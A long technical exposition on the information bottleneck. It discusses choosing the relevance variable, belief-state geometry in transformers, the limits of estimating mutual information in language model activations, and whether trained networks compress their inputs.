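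The problem is visible in a plot of the largest possible I(T;Y) against I(X;T). With 10% noise, the curve starts with a slope of 0.64 and gradually flattens, and each β corresponds to the point where the slope is 1/β. Without noise, the curve is a straight line of slope 1 until I(T;Y) reaches H(Y), and then it is flat. Varying β no longer traces this curve. Any β above 1 leads to the corner, where T has all the information about Y and nothing else, and any β below 1 leads to keeping nothing. At β = 1, all the points on the rising line are equally good.

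This is not a problem for someone who wants the corner. Kolchinsky and colleagues observe that the ordinary objective is then a robust way to find it, because the exact β does not matter. But the summary at the corner only relabels Y, so we learn little from it about how X represents Y.

The rest of the line also contains trivial summaries. If Y is an exact copy of A, T can equal A half the time and be blank otherwise. T then carries half a bit about X and half a bit about Y, which puts it on the optimal line. This works whenever Y is a deterministic function of X, and we can reach every point on the line by changing how often T is blank. With a thousand classes of images, a summary that gives the exact class but is sometimes blank scores just as well as one that merges border collies with golden retrievers before merging either with teapots.

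A third caveat is that if a multilayer classifier makes no errors, every layer must carry all the information about Y, so the layers can differ in how much they compress X but not in how well they predict Y. All three caveats hold approximately when Y is nearly deterministic.

Kolchinsky and colleagues repair the first problem by squaring the price, and maximise

I(T;Y) − γ I(X;T)².

On the rising line, each extra bit T carries about X still adds one bit about Y, but the squared objective penalizes each bit more than the last. When T carries r bits about X, the marginal penalty is 2γr per bit, so the best point is r = 1/(2γ), or the corner if that comes first. Where Y copies A exactly, the best r is half a bit for γ = 1 and a quarter of a bit for γ = 2. Varying γ traces the whole line, and the squared objective also works for curved trade-offs.

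They tested both objectives on MNIST. With the ordinary one, they found only three kinds of solution, namely no compression, the corner, and complete collapse. With the squared one, they found solutions all along the line, and the network grouped the ten digits into fewer clusters as γ rose. The groups had no obvious meaning. In one run with three clusters, 1 and 7 each had their own and the other eight digits shared the third, while other runs with the same γ grouped the digits differently. Squaring the compression term restores control over how much T keeps, but many different summaries are still equally good at each point.

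## What should a representation's information be relevant to?

In the two-bit example, the bottleneck kept A and dropped B because Y was a noisy copy of A. If Y were a noisy copy of B instead, the best summary at β = 1.7 would be B with 16% of its values flipped, and no value of β would make A worth keeping. X and the equations would be unchanged, so the choice of Y determines which information is relevant, not the bottleneck.

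Tishby and colleagues suggested choosing the relevance variable Y to suit the goal. For text, Y could be parts of speech for checking grammar, or the dictionary senses of ambiguous words for retrieving documents. Other researchers have since proposed relevance variables that require less knowledge of the task, or none. These variables differ a good deal in what information they preserve.

### Labels, nuisances and invariances

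When Y is a class label, the summary keeps whatever helps to separate the classes and drops the differences within each class. It can keep information the user doesn't want. For example, if the label is a dog's breed and owners photograph some breeds mostly indoors, the background carries information about the breed, and the bottleneck will keep some of it.

Chechik and Tishby, in *Extracting Relevant Structures with Side Information*, deal with this by adding a second variable, Y⁻, for the summary to ignore. They argue that it is often easier to say what is irrelevant than what is relevant. A biologist looking for signs of a disease in gene activity may not know what to look for, but can supply data from healthy tissue as an example of what to disregard. The method minimises

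I(X;T) − β [I(T;Y⁺) − μ I(T;Y⁻)],

where Y⁺ is the relevance variable and μ sets the penalty for information about Y⁻. Suppose that Y⁺ reveals both A and B exactly. The ordinary bottleneck then has no reason to prefer one bit to the other. If Y⁻ is B, then at β = 3 and μ = 1 keeping A scores −2, keeping both bits scores −1 and keeping B scores 1. Lower is better, so the best summary is A.

They tested the method on messages from two newsgroups with similar vocabulary, one about PC hardware and one about Mac hardware. They grouped the 2,000 most frequent words so that the groups carried information about the hardware messages but little about messages from four science newsgroups. When they used the best word groups to sort the hardware messages into two piles, about 63% landed in the right one, compared with 55% when they formed the groups without the science messages. Random sorting would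 get about half right, so the gain is modest.

A label or a pair of variables still fixes one task. In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) wanted to compress images for tasks that no one had yet specified. In their method, the user specifies which inputs count as equivalent, such as an image and a slightly brighter copy of it. The compressed summary must then preserve the information needed to predict every Y whose probabilities are the same for equivalent inputs. There are usually infinitely many such tasks, but the hardest is to identify the group of equivalent inputs that x belongs to. A function M(x) that does this is called a maximal invariant. It gives two inputs the same value exactly when they are equivalent, so a summary that preserves M(X) is good enough for every task in the family.

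Dubois and colleagues prove that the smallest number of bits that keeps the extra prediction loss on every such task below δ bits is

H(M(X)) − δ,

or zero if δ is larger than H(M(X)). Take 1,000 flips of a fair coin, and suppose that only tasks that ignore the order of the flips matter. The number of heads is then a maximal invariant, and it has an entropy of about 6 bits, compared with 1,000 for the full sequence. For photographs, they treated an image as equivalent to its caption, and their compressor needed over 1,000 times fewer bits than JPEG on the ImageNet collection without making classification worse.

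The single-task bottleneck is a special case in which two inputs are equivalent if they imply the same label probabilities. The user has to specify an invariance instead of a task, and the summary loses anything that the chosen transformations change. For instance, if a shifted image counts as equivalent to the original, the summary can discard a dog's position, and a later task that needs that position will fail.

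### The next token and the whole future

Language models are trained to predict the next token, which suggests using that token as Y instead. A summary then keeps whatever changes the token's probabilities and loses anything that bears only on later text. Suppose a process emits two random bits, then their XOR (0 if the bits are equal, 1 if they differ), and then starts again with two new bits. If we know where each group of three begins, the best summary of the past is as follows.

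| Last token seen | What to keep for the next token | What to keep for the whole future |
|---|---|---|
| First random bit | Nothing | The first bit |
| Second random bit | Whether the two bits are equal | Whether the two bits are equal |
| XOR | Nothing | Nothing |

Suppose a sequence consists of two independent fair coin flips followed by their XOR. The first bit carries no information about the next token, but it carries 1 bit about the next two tokens together, because the second bit and the XOR determine the first. An information bottleneck whose target Y is the next token therefore drops the first bit at every β, the weight on information about Y. If Y is the next two tokens, the bottleneck keeps all of the first bit once β exceeds 1.

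Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, proposed using the whole future as Y. They define predictive information as the mutual information between the past and the future of a sequence,

I(past; future) = S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′),

where S(T) is the entropy of a stretch of length T. They offer a reason for this choice that does not depend on any one task. An animal's actions take time, so the only information that can help it is information about how the world will be when it acts.

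Any part of the entropy that grows in proportion to length cancels in this formula, so predictive information always grows more slowly than the length of the data. In the XOR process it never exceeds one bit. After a hundred complete groups and one more random bit, the past has 201 bits of entropy, 200 of which are irrelevant to the future.

If the process has K unknown parameters, predictive information grows like (K/2) log₂ N after N observations. Suppose we flip a coin of unknown bias 10,000 times, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Recording these flips can take thousands of bits, but they give us only about 6 bits of information about all later flips. For richer processes, predictive information grows as a power of N, and Bialek and colleagues saw hints that language is one of these. If it is, a summary that kept everything useful for predicting the rest of a text would need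 more and more space as the text went on.

The search for the predictive part of the past can be treated as a case of the information bottleneck. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* connects it to an older idea from physics, the causal state. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they imply the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Causal states solve the bottleneck problem by first maximizing information about the future and only then minimizing information about the past. The XOR process has five causal states: one before the first bit, two after the first bit and two after the second.

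### Beliefs about hidden states in transformers

In practice, no one tells the reader of a sequence where the groups of three begin. The best that a predictor can do is to keep a probability for each of the five states, and update all five after every token. This list of probabilities is a belief state. If η is the current list, written as a row, and token x arrives, the new list is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1),

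where each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, starting in one state, emits x and moves to another. The denominator, in which 1 is a column of ones, makes the probabilities add up to one.

The belief state contains all the information the past gives about the future, and it can change even when the next-token probabilities stay the same. Before any token arrives, the first token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 0, this rules out one of the five states, the one in which the process has just emitted a 1 as its first random bit. The second token is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

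Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, train only on next-token prediction. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on the XOR process, which has 36 possible belief states, and tested whether its activations distinguish belief states that imply the same next-token probabilities. They fitted a linear regression from the activations to the correct belief state, which failed on any one layer's activations but worked on those of all layers joined together. Distances between belief states in the fitted representation closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95), and matched the distances between next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). This comparison favours belief states because the regression was fitted to them, but no regression could separate states with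 identical next-token probabilities if the activations held only those probabilities.

Training on the next token preserves information about more than the next token because, as Shai and colleagues point out, each later token eventually becomes the next one. In the XOR process, a model that discards the first random bit predicts the next token just as well, but it cannot predict the XOR two steps later. A recurrent network carries all its memory forward in one state, so to predict perfectly it must keep everything relevant to the whole future in that state. The argument is weaker for transformers, since attention lets a later position look up the first bit again. Good prediction also doesn't require the linear layout that Shai and colleagues found. They cite a hand-built transformer that solves the XOR process perfectly, but whose belief states are not linearly readable.

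Large language models show a similar pattern on sequences they have never trained on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models, of up to 9 billion parameters, strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 artificial processes with hidden states. Linear probes recovered the belief states from the activations, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process.

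Part of that accuracy probably comes from traces of recent letters, because probes also did surprisingly well on most strings in which each letter depended on at most the one before it. To check whether next-token probabilities could account for the rest, Balcells and colleagues measured how well the belief state can be reconstructed from the correct next-token probabilities alone. In two of the four families of processes, the activations gave a better reconstruction. In a third, they did so for about half of the settings in most models. In the fourth, the belief state and the next-token probabilities are mathematically equivalent, so no linear probe could tell them apart.

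They also altered the activations at the last ten positions to match the belief state of a different string. The models' next-token probabilities moved towards those that the new belief state implied, whereas inserting a random belief state had no such effect. But a belief state contains the next-token probabilities, and these alone could have produced the change. When the researchers altered only the rest of the belief state, which holds information about the more distant future, they could detect the change in later layers but could not establish whether it affected any prediction after the current one.

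Choosing Y does not determine how a network arranges the relevant information, or how much of it the network discards. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on tokens that combined the outputs of five independent processes. Tracking all combinations of hidden states jointly takes 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations. The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which makes the beliefs about the five processes depend on each other, so that separate tracking loses information. The transformers' activations still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and only later expanded to recover the lost information. These experiments cannot distinguish between the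 next token and the whole future as the choice of Y, because each process was built so that its next output probabilities determine its belief state. They do show that a network can, for a while, use a compact representation instead of one that keeps all the relevant information.

### Later activations and distant surroundings

If we care about what the network does with an activation, the network's later activations are an obvious candidate for Y. They can come from a later position in the text or from a later layer at the same position. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains transformers to predict their own hidden state at the next position, to push them towards belief states. Using a later layer as Y gave the right answer in the toy layer with the ten copied flips.

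This is harder in real transformers, because each layer adds its output to the activation it received and passes on the sum, called the residual stream. If the toy network worked this way, all twenty values would reach the next layer whether or not anything used them. The next activation could then carry all 11 bits about the current one, so even copies of unused values would count as relevant.

We could avoid this by taking as Y only what the later layers add. But some of what they add will itself be a by-product that nothing reads, so the same problem returns one layer later. To stop it, we have to use the model's output as Y, which makes prediction the standard again. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this for SAEs in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, training them to keep the model's output probabilities the same. The resulting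 dictionaries explained more of the model's performance than ordinary SAEs did, with fewer features.

Physics offers a choice of Y that needs neither a task nor an output. Renormalisation describes a large system by repeatedly averaging over its small-scale detail, and the relevant quantities are the ones whose influence survives at large scales. Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, showed that the bottleneck can find the same quantities when X is a small block of the system and Y is everything beyond a buffer zone around the block. A thick buffer keeps the summary from including details of the block's edge that matter only to its immediate neighbours, so only long-range relationships remain.

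One of their examples is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They studied it on the surface of a cylinder, at the critical temperature where distant magnets start to influence one another strongly. The bottleneck keeps nothing until β reaches a threshold that grows exponentially with the length of the buffer. The first thing it then keeps is the magnetisation, the excess of up over down, which is also the most relevant quantity according to renormalisation. Their formula gives a threshold of about 5 if the buffer is as long as the cylinder's circumference, and about 23 if it is twice as long. Numerical solutions on a cylinder only three magnets around agreed closely with the theory.

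Gordon and colleagues say the appeal of this approach is that "the system itself defines relevance". Someone still has to choose the block and the buffer, although the buffer's exact size stops mattering in the limit of a very thick buffer. The analogue for text would be to take a passage as X, skip the next few pages, and use what follows as Y. A summary of X that preserves information about Y would probably keep the subject and drop the spelling. Bialek and colleagues similarly require their measure of complexity to ignore misspellings that a reader could correct from the neighbouring letters. The proof, however, relies on short-range interactions between neighbours, and no one has shown that text or a language model's activations have this property.

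### Is the method circular?

If the user must choose what is relevant, the bottleneck seems to assume what it is supposed to find. This objection applies in some form to every candidate for Y. If Y is the next token, we are again measuring importance by predictions, and rare or delayed effects count for little. Using the whole future as Y accounts for delayed effects, but it still measures importance by prediction, and it counts everything an activation reveals about later text even if the model never uses that information.

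Defining relevance by human concepts, such as "is in French" or "expresses anger", makes it depend on the investigator's interests. *Concept frustration* (2026) considers models that first predict a list of known concepts from a network's activations and then predict an outcome from those concepts alone. When the outcome depends strongly on unlisted concepts, such a model can be less accurate than one that uses the activations directly. A bottleneck aimed at the listed concepts would also discard the unlisted ones, and its result would not show that they had been there.

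Making Y as broad as possible does not solve the problem either. If one relevance variable includes another, as the whole future includes the next token, a summary that keeps all the information about the broader one also keeps all the information about the narrower one. Broadening Y therefore loses nothing about the narrower variable, but it makes the summary less selective. When Y = X, everything is relevant and the method no longer selects anything. Specifying what is irrelevant also takes outside knowledge. *Sufficient Dimensionality Reduction with Irrelevance Statistics*, which develops the idea of side information further, calls irrelevance "inherently ill defined in the purely unsupervised case".

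The objection is correct that no calculation on X alone can determine what matters. But this counts against the bottleneck only if some other criterion avoids choosing what the information should be relevant to, and the usual criteria also require that choice, though less visibly. It is built into the squared error of an ordinary SAE, and into the
decision about which output to measure, and on what text, in an ablation study.

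In the bottleneck, the choice of what counts as relevant is a named variable, so others can dispute or replace it. Chechik and Tishby say that picking a different variable to ignore is "equivalent to asking different questions about the data analysed". Researchers can also measure one network against several variables and compare the scores. Conklin and colleagues, for example, used the same estimator to measure language models' information about the tokens that follow and about human preferences. The comparison can be more informative than any single score. In the XOR process, the first bit scores 0 when Y is the next token and 1 when Y is the next two tokens. Someone who saw only the first score would discard the bit, but with both scores they would know to look for its effect two tokens later.

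## Can mutual information be measured in high-dimensional activations?

We could score the XOR process exactly because we knew every probability in it. No one knows the probabilities of real texts or of the activations they produce, so researchers have to estimate mutual information in a language model from samples. Even a perfect estimate might be of little use, because in an ordinary network the exact value is often infinite or the same at every layer.

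### The exact value in a deterministic network

A trained network normally computes its activations without randomness, so the input X determines the activation T. As Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), this makes I(X;T) infinite if X and T are continuous, because a real number can hold unlimited information. If X has finitely many values and each gives a different activation, I(X;T) equals H(X), which depends only on the dataset.

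Text is of the second kind. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different last-token activations in a standard language model. The paper also compares the activations of every pair among 100,000 prompts in several models and finds no two that coincide. If those prompts are equally likely, the activation at any layer carries log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits about the prompt. The proof also covers randomly initialised models, so this number cannot distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to the model's output probabilities, which would also identify the whole prompt.

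Choosing another relevance variable Y does not help distinguish the layers. If each layer's activations T are a one-to-one function of the prompt, they carry exactly as much information about Y as the prompt does, so every layer gets the same score for a given Y.

The proof treats activations as real numbers, but computers round them. The smallest version of GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, which take up to 16,000 bits to specify. Its activation at each token has 768 numbers, which hold only 12,288 bits at 16 bits each, so some long prompts must share an activation at that precision. The search for collisions suggests such pairs are rare in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues also found none after rounding the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits.

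### One neuron, two bin widths

Published values of I(X;T) nevertheless differ between layers and change during training. In deterministic networks, this variation comes from something the analyst adds, usually the binning of activations.

Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single neuron that outputs tanh(wx + b), a number between −1 and 1. The inputs are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the neuron learns to separate 3 from the others, with b at about −2.3w. If the inputs are equally likely, the output carries exactly 2 bits about the input whenever w isn't zero. Estimating this information by sorting the outputs into bins gives different answers.

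| w | Outputs for the four inputs | Bins of width 1 | Bins of width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.79, −0.58, −0.25, 0.14 | 0.81 bits | 2 bits |
| 1 | −1.00, −1.00, −0.86, 0.60 | 0.81 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 2 | −1.00, −1.00, −0.99, 0.89 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |

As w grows, the neuron seems to lose more than one bit of information if the bins are narrow and none if they are wide. The actual change is in the spacing of the outputs, three of which move close together near −1. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that binned values measure how tightly a network clusters its inputs, which matters for a dispute over whether networks compress their inputs during training. They repeated a well-known experiment on a small network with a dataset of 4,096 inputs and found that as the bins shrink, the curves of estimated mutual information for all layers approach 12 bits, the entropy of the dataset.

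Wide layers reach that ceiling even with coarse bins. Goldfeld and colleagues gave each unit only two bins in a network that classifies handwritten digits, and nearly all of 10,000 images still produced different combinations of bins in every layer and throughout training.

Adding noise to the activation also makes I(X;T) finite, but its value then depends on the noise level, much as it depends on the bin width when binning. For an activation with independent Gaussian entries, halving a small noise level adds about one bit per entry, or 768 bits for a layer of GPT-2's size. The noise level can also change the trend. At a level of 0.01, the single neuron's information rises and then falls in steps as its outputs merge. With much more noise, the three crowded outputs are indistinguishable from the start, and the information only rises.

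Goldfeld and colleagues therefore train the network with the noise, which makes the noise part of the computation they measure. If an analyst adds noise afterwards just to get a finite number, that number applies to a noisy network that no one uses. Their digit classifier made about 50 errors on 10,000 images without noise, 51 with a noise level of 0.1, and 86 with 0.2.

### How estimators work

Once we have added noise, or chosen a Y for which the mutual information is finite and informative, we still have to estimate it. Binning does this by counting how often each combination of bins occurs. This fails quickly as dimensions are added. An activation vector with 768 entries and two bins per entry has 2⁷⁶⁸ possible combinations, so nearly every sample lands in a combination of its own.

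Instead of using fixed bins, nearest-neighbour estimators estimate entropy from the distance between each sample and its k-th nearest neighbour. This distance is shorter where samples are denser. According to Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, these methods need little computation and are accurate in a few dimensions but fail in many.

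Variational estimators use the fact that mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution we would get by pairing them at random. They train a network called a critic to give real pairs a high score s(x,y) and shuffled pairs a low one. MINE, the best known, maximises

E_real[s(x,y)] − ln E_shuffled[exp s(x,y)].

This estimate never exceeds the true mutual information when the averages are exact, but it can when they are computed from a finite sample. A few rare shuffled pairs with very high scores may dominate the second average, and the sample usually misses them.

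InfoNCE, another variational estimator, takes a batch of k real pairs and asks the critic to pick out each x's partner from the k candidates. Its estimate is

(1/k) Σᵢ ln [ exp s(xᵢ,yᵢ) / ((1/k) Σⱼ exp s(xᵢ,yⱼ)) ].

The sum in the denominator includes the term in the numerator, so the fraction cannot exceed k and the estimate cannot exceed log k. With 128 pairs per batch, the InfoNCE estimate is at most 7 bits. An estimate of 100 bits would require batches of at least 2¹⁰⁰ pairs.

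Generative estimators model the distributions themselves. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, train one model to predict X and another to predict X from Y, then subtract the second loss from the first. Each loss overstates an entropy, so the difference can be too high or too low. MINDE, a newer method, adds noise to X and trains a diffusion model to estimate which direction would make the noisy value more probable, with and without Y. The more Y changes that direction, summed over all noise levels, the more information Y carries about X.

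*Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) includes a test on ten-dimensional discrete data with a true mutual information of 0.5. MINE gave 1.10, and SMILE, a version of MINE that limits the critic's scores, gave 1.60, even though both use formulas that are lower bounds in theory. MINDE gave 0.25. A new diffusion method designed for discrete data came closest, at 0.48.

### What N samples can guarantee

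McAllester and Stratos proved a limit that no cleverer estimator can escape. They consider any procedure that takes N samples and reports a number that is at most the true mutual information with 99% confidence, whatever the distribution. On any data, with at least 50 samples, such a procedure will report no more than

2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96% of the time. For a million samples, this is 33 nats, or 47 bits.

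A stricter limit of ln N applies when we know the joint distribution of X and Y exactly but can only sample from their separate distributions. With a million samples, we can then guarantee a lower bound of only about 14 nats, or 20 bits. To see why, suppose we want a lower bound on KL(p‖q), where we know p and have N samples from q. Now suppose we replace q with a mixture that draws from p one time in N and from q otherwise. The mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that p gives it, so p's divergence from the mixture is at most ln N. But N samples from the mixture have at least a one in four chance of containing no draw from p, and then they look exactly like samples from q. An estimator that often reported more than ln N on samples from q would therefore also do so on samples from the mixture, where that answer is wrong.

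The proof of the general limit relies on repeats. Suppose a million sampled activations are all different. They might come from an endless supply of possible activations, or from a list of 100 trillion equally likely ones, since a million draws from that list would contain a repeat only about one time in 200. An activation drawn from the list has an entropy of about 47 bits and cannot carry more information than that, so an estimator designed to avoid overestimates cannot return a higher value.

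A language model's activation may well carry far more. Twenty tokens chosen at random from GPT-2's vocabulary contain 312 bits. If the activation at the last token identifies the prompt, it carries all 312 bits, but an estimator would need about 10⁴⁶ samples to guarantee that figure. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid this limit because their argument uses the network's architecture instead of treating the activations as samples from an unknown distribution. They also give an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the activations at every position in one layer. It tries candidate tokens at the first position until one reproduces the activation there, then moves to the next position. It recovered all 100 of their twenty-token test prompts from GPT-2, including some made of random tokens.

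The limit contradicts the original MINE paper's theorem that a modest number of samples is enough for accurate estimates. McAllester and Stratos traced the conflict to a misapplied inequality in its proof. Their own result shows that, without assumptions about the distribution, an estimate of a large value cannot be guaranteed accurate, though it may still be accurate.

### The cost of dimensions

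The limit of McAllester and Stratos depends on the amount of information. Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) proved a separate limit that depends on d, the number of entries in the activation. In *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation*, they showed that the number of samples needed to estimate the entropy of an activation with Gaussian noise of known size added grows exponentially with d in the worst case, whatever the estimator. This entropy is needed to calculate I(X;T) in a noisy network.

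In the hard cases, the activation always lands on one of exponentially many points, which are spaced like the codewords in a codebook, far enough apart that noise rarely makes one look like another. Estimating the entropy requires learning how evenly the activation uses these points, and the number of samples this takes also grows exponentially with the dimension d. Assuming a smooth distribution does not help, because blurring the points with part of the noise makes the distribution smooth but leaves the problem just as hard.

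Their estimator improves at the best possible rate as the number of samples N grows, but with noise of about 0.1, it still needs at least 2^(0.99d) samples to avoid a noticeable bias in the worst case. For d = 768 dimensions, that is about 10²²⁹ samples.

Estimating mutual information may take far fewer samples for real activations than in the worst case. Goldfeld and colleagues tested a small network whose widest hidden layer had ten units. In theory they needed four billion samples, but their estimates stopped changing at four million. The same check can't be done for layers with hundreds of units, because no one can collect enough samples to see where the estimates settle.

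### Where estimators stood in 2026

In July 2026, Foresti and colleagues published a benchmark that tests seven estimators on data with known mutual information. Some of the data are synthetic, and others are pairs of real images that share only a known property, such as the digit they show, so their mutual information equals the entropy of that property. No estimator performed best in every test.

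In one to three dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were generally more accurate than variational ones, especially when mutual information was high. Variational estimators worked with as few as 500 samples when the true value was low, but their estimates levelled off when it was high. Generative estimators scaled best to high dimensions but needed the most data, and they tended to overestimate mutual information when they had too few samples.

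At the largest values in the benchmark, two 64-dimensional Gaussian variables shared 128 nats (185 bits), and the generative estimator MINDE recovered about 100 nats from 100,000 samples. Foresti and colleagues then passed each entry through a one-to-one function that makes its values uniformly distributed. This leaves the true value at 128 nats, but MINDE's estimate fell to about 50. Two layers of a network could easily differ in the same way, and an analyst who saw the estimate halve between them would probably conclude that the second layer had discarded information.

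Foresti and colleagues also argue that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information, even in one dimension. Let X be a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, and Y the one of n equal intervals it falls in. Then I(X;Y) = ln n, but N samples fall in at most N intervals, so an estimate made without further assumptions cannot exceed ln N. Reaching the true value therefore takes at least n samples, which equals e^I(X;Y).

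Large values of mutual information are not all equally hard to estimate. MINDE's 100 nats are far more than the logarithm of 100,000, which is 11.5, but the Gaussian data spread their information over 64 pairs of entries, with 2 nats in each. According to Foresti and colleagues, estimation stays manageable as long as the amount of information per pair does. When a single pair holds a lot of information, one value determines the other so precisely that rounding matters. Two Gaussian numbers with a correlation of 0.999999 share about 6.6 nats, and an error in the sixth decimal place of the correlation, about the precision of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, is enough to spoil the answer.

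Compressing the data first often helped. The variational estimators failed on raw colour photographs from CIFAR-10, but once a trained image classifier had reduced each photograph to 16 numbers, MINE's error was at most 0.02 nats. Compression can discard the information we want to measure, so we can trust the estimate only if we have reason to think the smaller representation keeps it.

### Dependence with few latent dimensions

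*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) reports that high dimensions do little harm to estimates when the dependence between X and Y runs through a small number of hidden, or latent, dimensions. In the paper's main test, ten pairs of correlated Gaussian numbers share 4 bits of mutual information, and two fixed random networks turn each side into 500 numbers. The table compares several estimators on this task, including GAN-DIME, a recent variational method, and LMI, which compresses X and Y before estimating.

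| Estimator | 256 samples | 16,384 samples |
|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.65 bits | 1.6 bits |
| GAN-DIME | 1.14 bits | 3.51 bits |
| MINDE | failed | 131 bits |
| InfoNCE with the checks of Abdelaleem and colleagues | 4.1 ± 0.2 bits | 3.7 ± 0.1 bits |

A standard nearest-neighbour estimator gave estimates of between 1 and 2.8 bits. MINDE did well on the benchmark's Gaussian data, but here it was wrong by a factor of more than thirty.

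The successful critic compresses X and Y to a few numbers each and scores a pair by the dot product of the two lists. It therefore has to learn only the shared dimensions. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 latent dimensions, the estimate captured only part of the information, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 latent dimensions, it stayed far below 4 bits.

The first of several checks in their procedure guards against overfitting. During training, the estimate on the training data keeps rising, while the estimate on held-out data rises and then collapses. They stop at the held-out peak and report the training value at that point, because the held-out value tends to be too low. They then repeat this with critics that compress to more and more numbers until the estimate levels off.

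Finally, they split the data into two equal parts, then three, up to ten, and estimate the information in each part. If the average estimate changes along a straight line as the parts get smaller, they extend the line back to an infinite amount of data. If it curves, they discard the smallest parts and try again. If too few points remain, the procedure returns "estimation unreliable" instead of a number.

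The checks can miss a failure. GAN-DIME's estimate from 256 samples passed the numerical test for curvature and had an error bar of 0.15 bits, but it was nearly 3 bits too low. The problem was visible only in how the points lay around the line. Abdelaleem and colleagues also warn that a straight line proves little if the critic is too limited to find the dependence.

They tested synthetic data and images, but not language models. Whether the condition holds for a language model's activations depends on Y. If Y is the language of the text, a few latent dimensions seem plausible. If Y is a prompt of twenty random tokens, the dependence involves twenty separate choices from a large vocabulary, so a few dimensions are unlikely to be enough. If Y is the text that follows, it is harder to judge. Shai and colleagues' toy transformers needed only about ten dimensions to track five simple processes.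 But Bialek and colleagues hint that the predictive information in language keeps growing as the text gets longer, which suggests that real text may need many more.

The checks also cannot verify the condition. The estimate levels off when this critic can detect no more dependence with this many samples, which can happen even if hundreds of dependencies remain, each too weak to detect. A check that could certify large values for any distribution would provide the guarantee that McAllester and Stratos proved impossible.

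Assuming a particular distribution also makes estimation feasible. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, measured how much information up to about 10,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex carry about which of 32 images the mouse sees. They assumed that, for a given image, each neuron fires independently of the others, so they only had to estimate one firing probability for each neuron and image, instead of a probability for every pattern of activity. About 500 neurons were enough to come within 1% of the 5-bit maximum.

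The assumption described the correlations between neurons well for simple striped patterns and poorly for recordings from a salamander's retina. In a network with redundant copies, it can lead to a large overestimate of the information. If ten units hold copies of a single reading of a coin flip, and that reading has a 10% chance of error, together they carry 0.531 bits about the flip. Treating them as ten independent readings gives 0.997 bits.

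### Which comparisons are sound

Estimates are most reliable when Y has few possible values. A yes-or-no property has at most 1 bit of entropy, far below the limits on how much mutual information a sample can guarantee. Shuffling the labels gives a baseline estimate for an activation that carries no information about the property. If the estimate with the true labels is clearly higher than this baseline on held-out data, the activation carries information about the property.

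Rankings can also be sound if the data, the estimator and its settings stay fixed. For example, we can compare how much the same activations reveal about two properties that each take few values, then check that the order stays the same with a different critic or sample size. The meaning of such a ranking still depends on the method. With bins of width 0.1, the single neuron scores higher at w = 0.2 than at w = 2. This is a fair comparison of how spread out its outputs are, but the exact information is 2 bits in both cases.

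Comparing layers is riskier, even with one estimator and one dataset, because layers differ in width and in the shapes of their distributions. The data-processing inequality provides a partial test, because a later layer cannot carry more information about Y than an earlier one if we include the activations at all positions. If the estimate rises anyway, the information has only become easier for the estimator to find. Some researchers argue that we should measure this ease instead.

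Absolute values of mutual information can be compared across studies only if the studies use the same bins or noise, and the same applies to claims that a layer keeps some percentage of its input. Differences between values near an estimator's ceiling mean little, since InfoNCE with batches of 128 gives about 7 bits whether the true value is 8 bits or 800. A value near zero is also weak evidence that the information is missing, because 4 bits spread over 500 dimensions can produce the same result.

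## Do trained networks discard the information they do not need?

The information bottleneck describes an ideal summary, but ordinary training does not require a network to produce one. Some researchers have argued that training moves networks towards it anyway. A language model cannot literally discard information about its input, however, since Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. The dispute is therefore about whether unneeded details become less prominent in the activations during training, and whether this helps the network.

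### The information plane

*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) proposed plotting each layer of a classifier as a point on an "information plane". The horizontal axis is I(X;T), the layer's information about the input, and the vertical axis is I(T;Y), its information about the correct label. The best possible trade-offs between the two form a curve, so we can see how far each layer is from optimal.

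They also argued that compression is necessary for generalisation, which means doing well on inputs outside the training set. A network trained on only a sample of the data may appear to hold more information about the labels than it does. Their bound on this overestimate doubles with each extra bit that T keeps about X, and halving it again takes four times as many training examples. But the bound describes the worst case, so it does not show that a network that keeps more bits will generalise worse.

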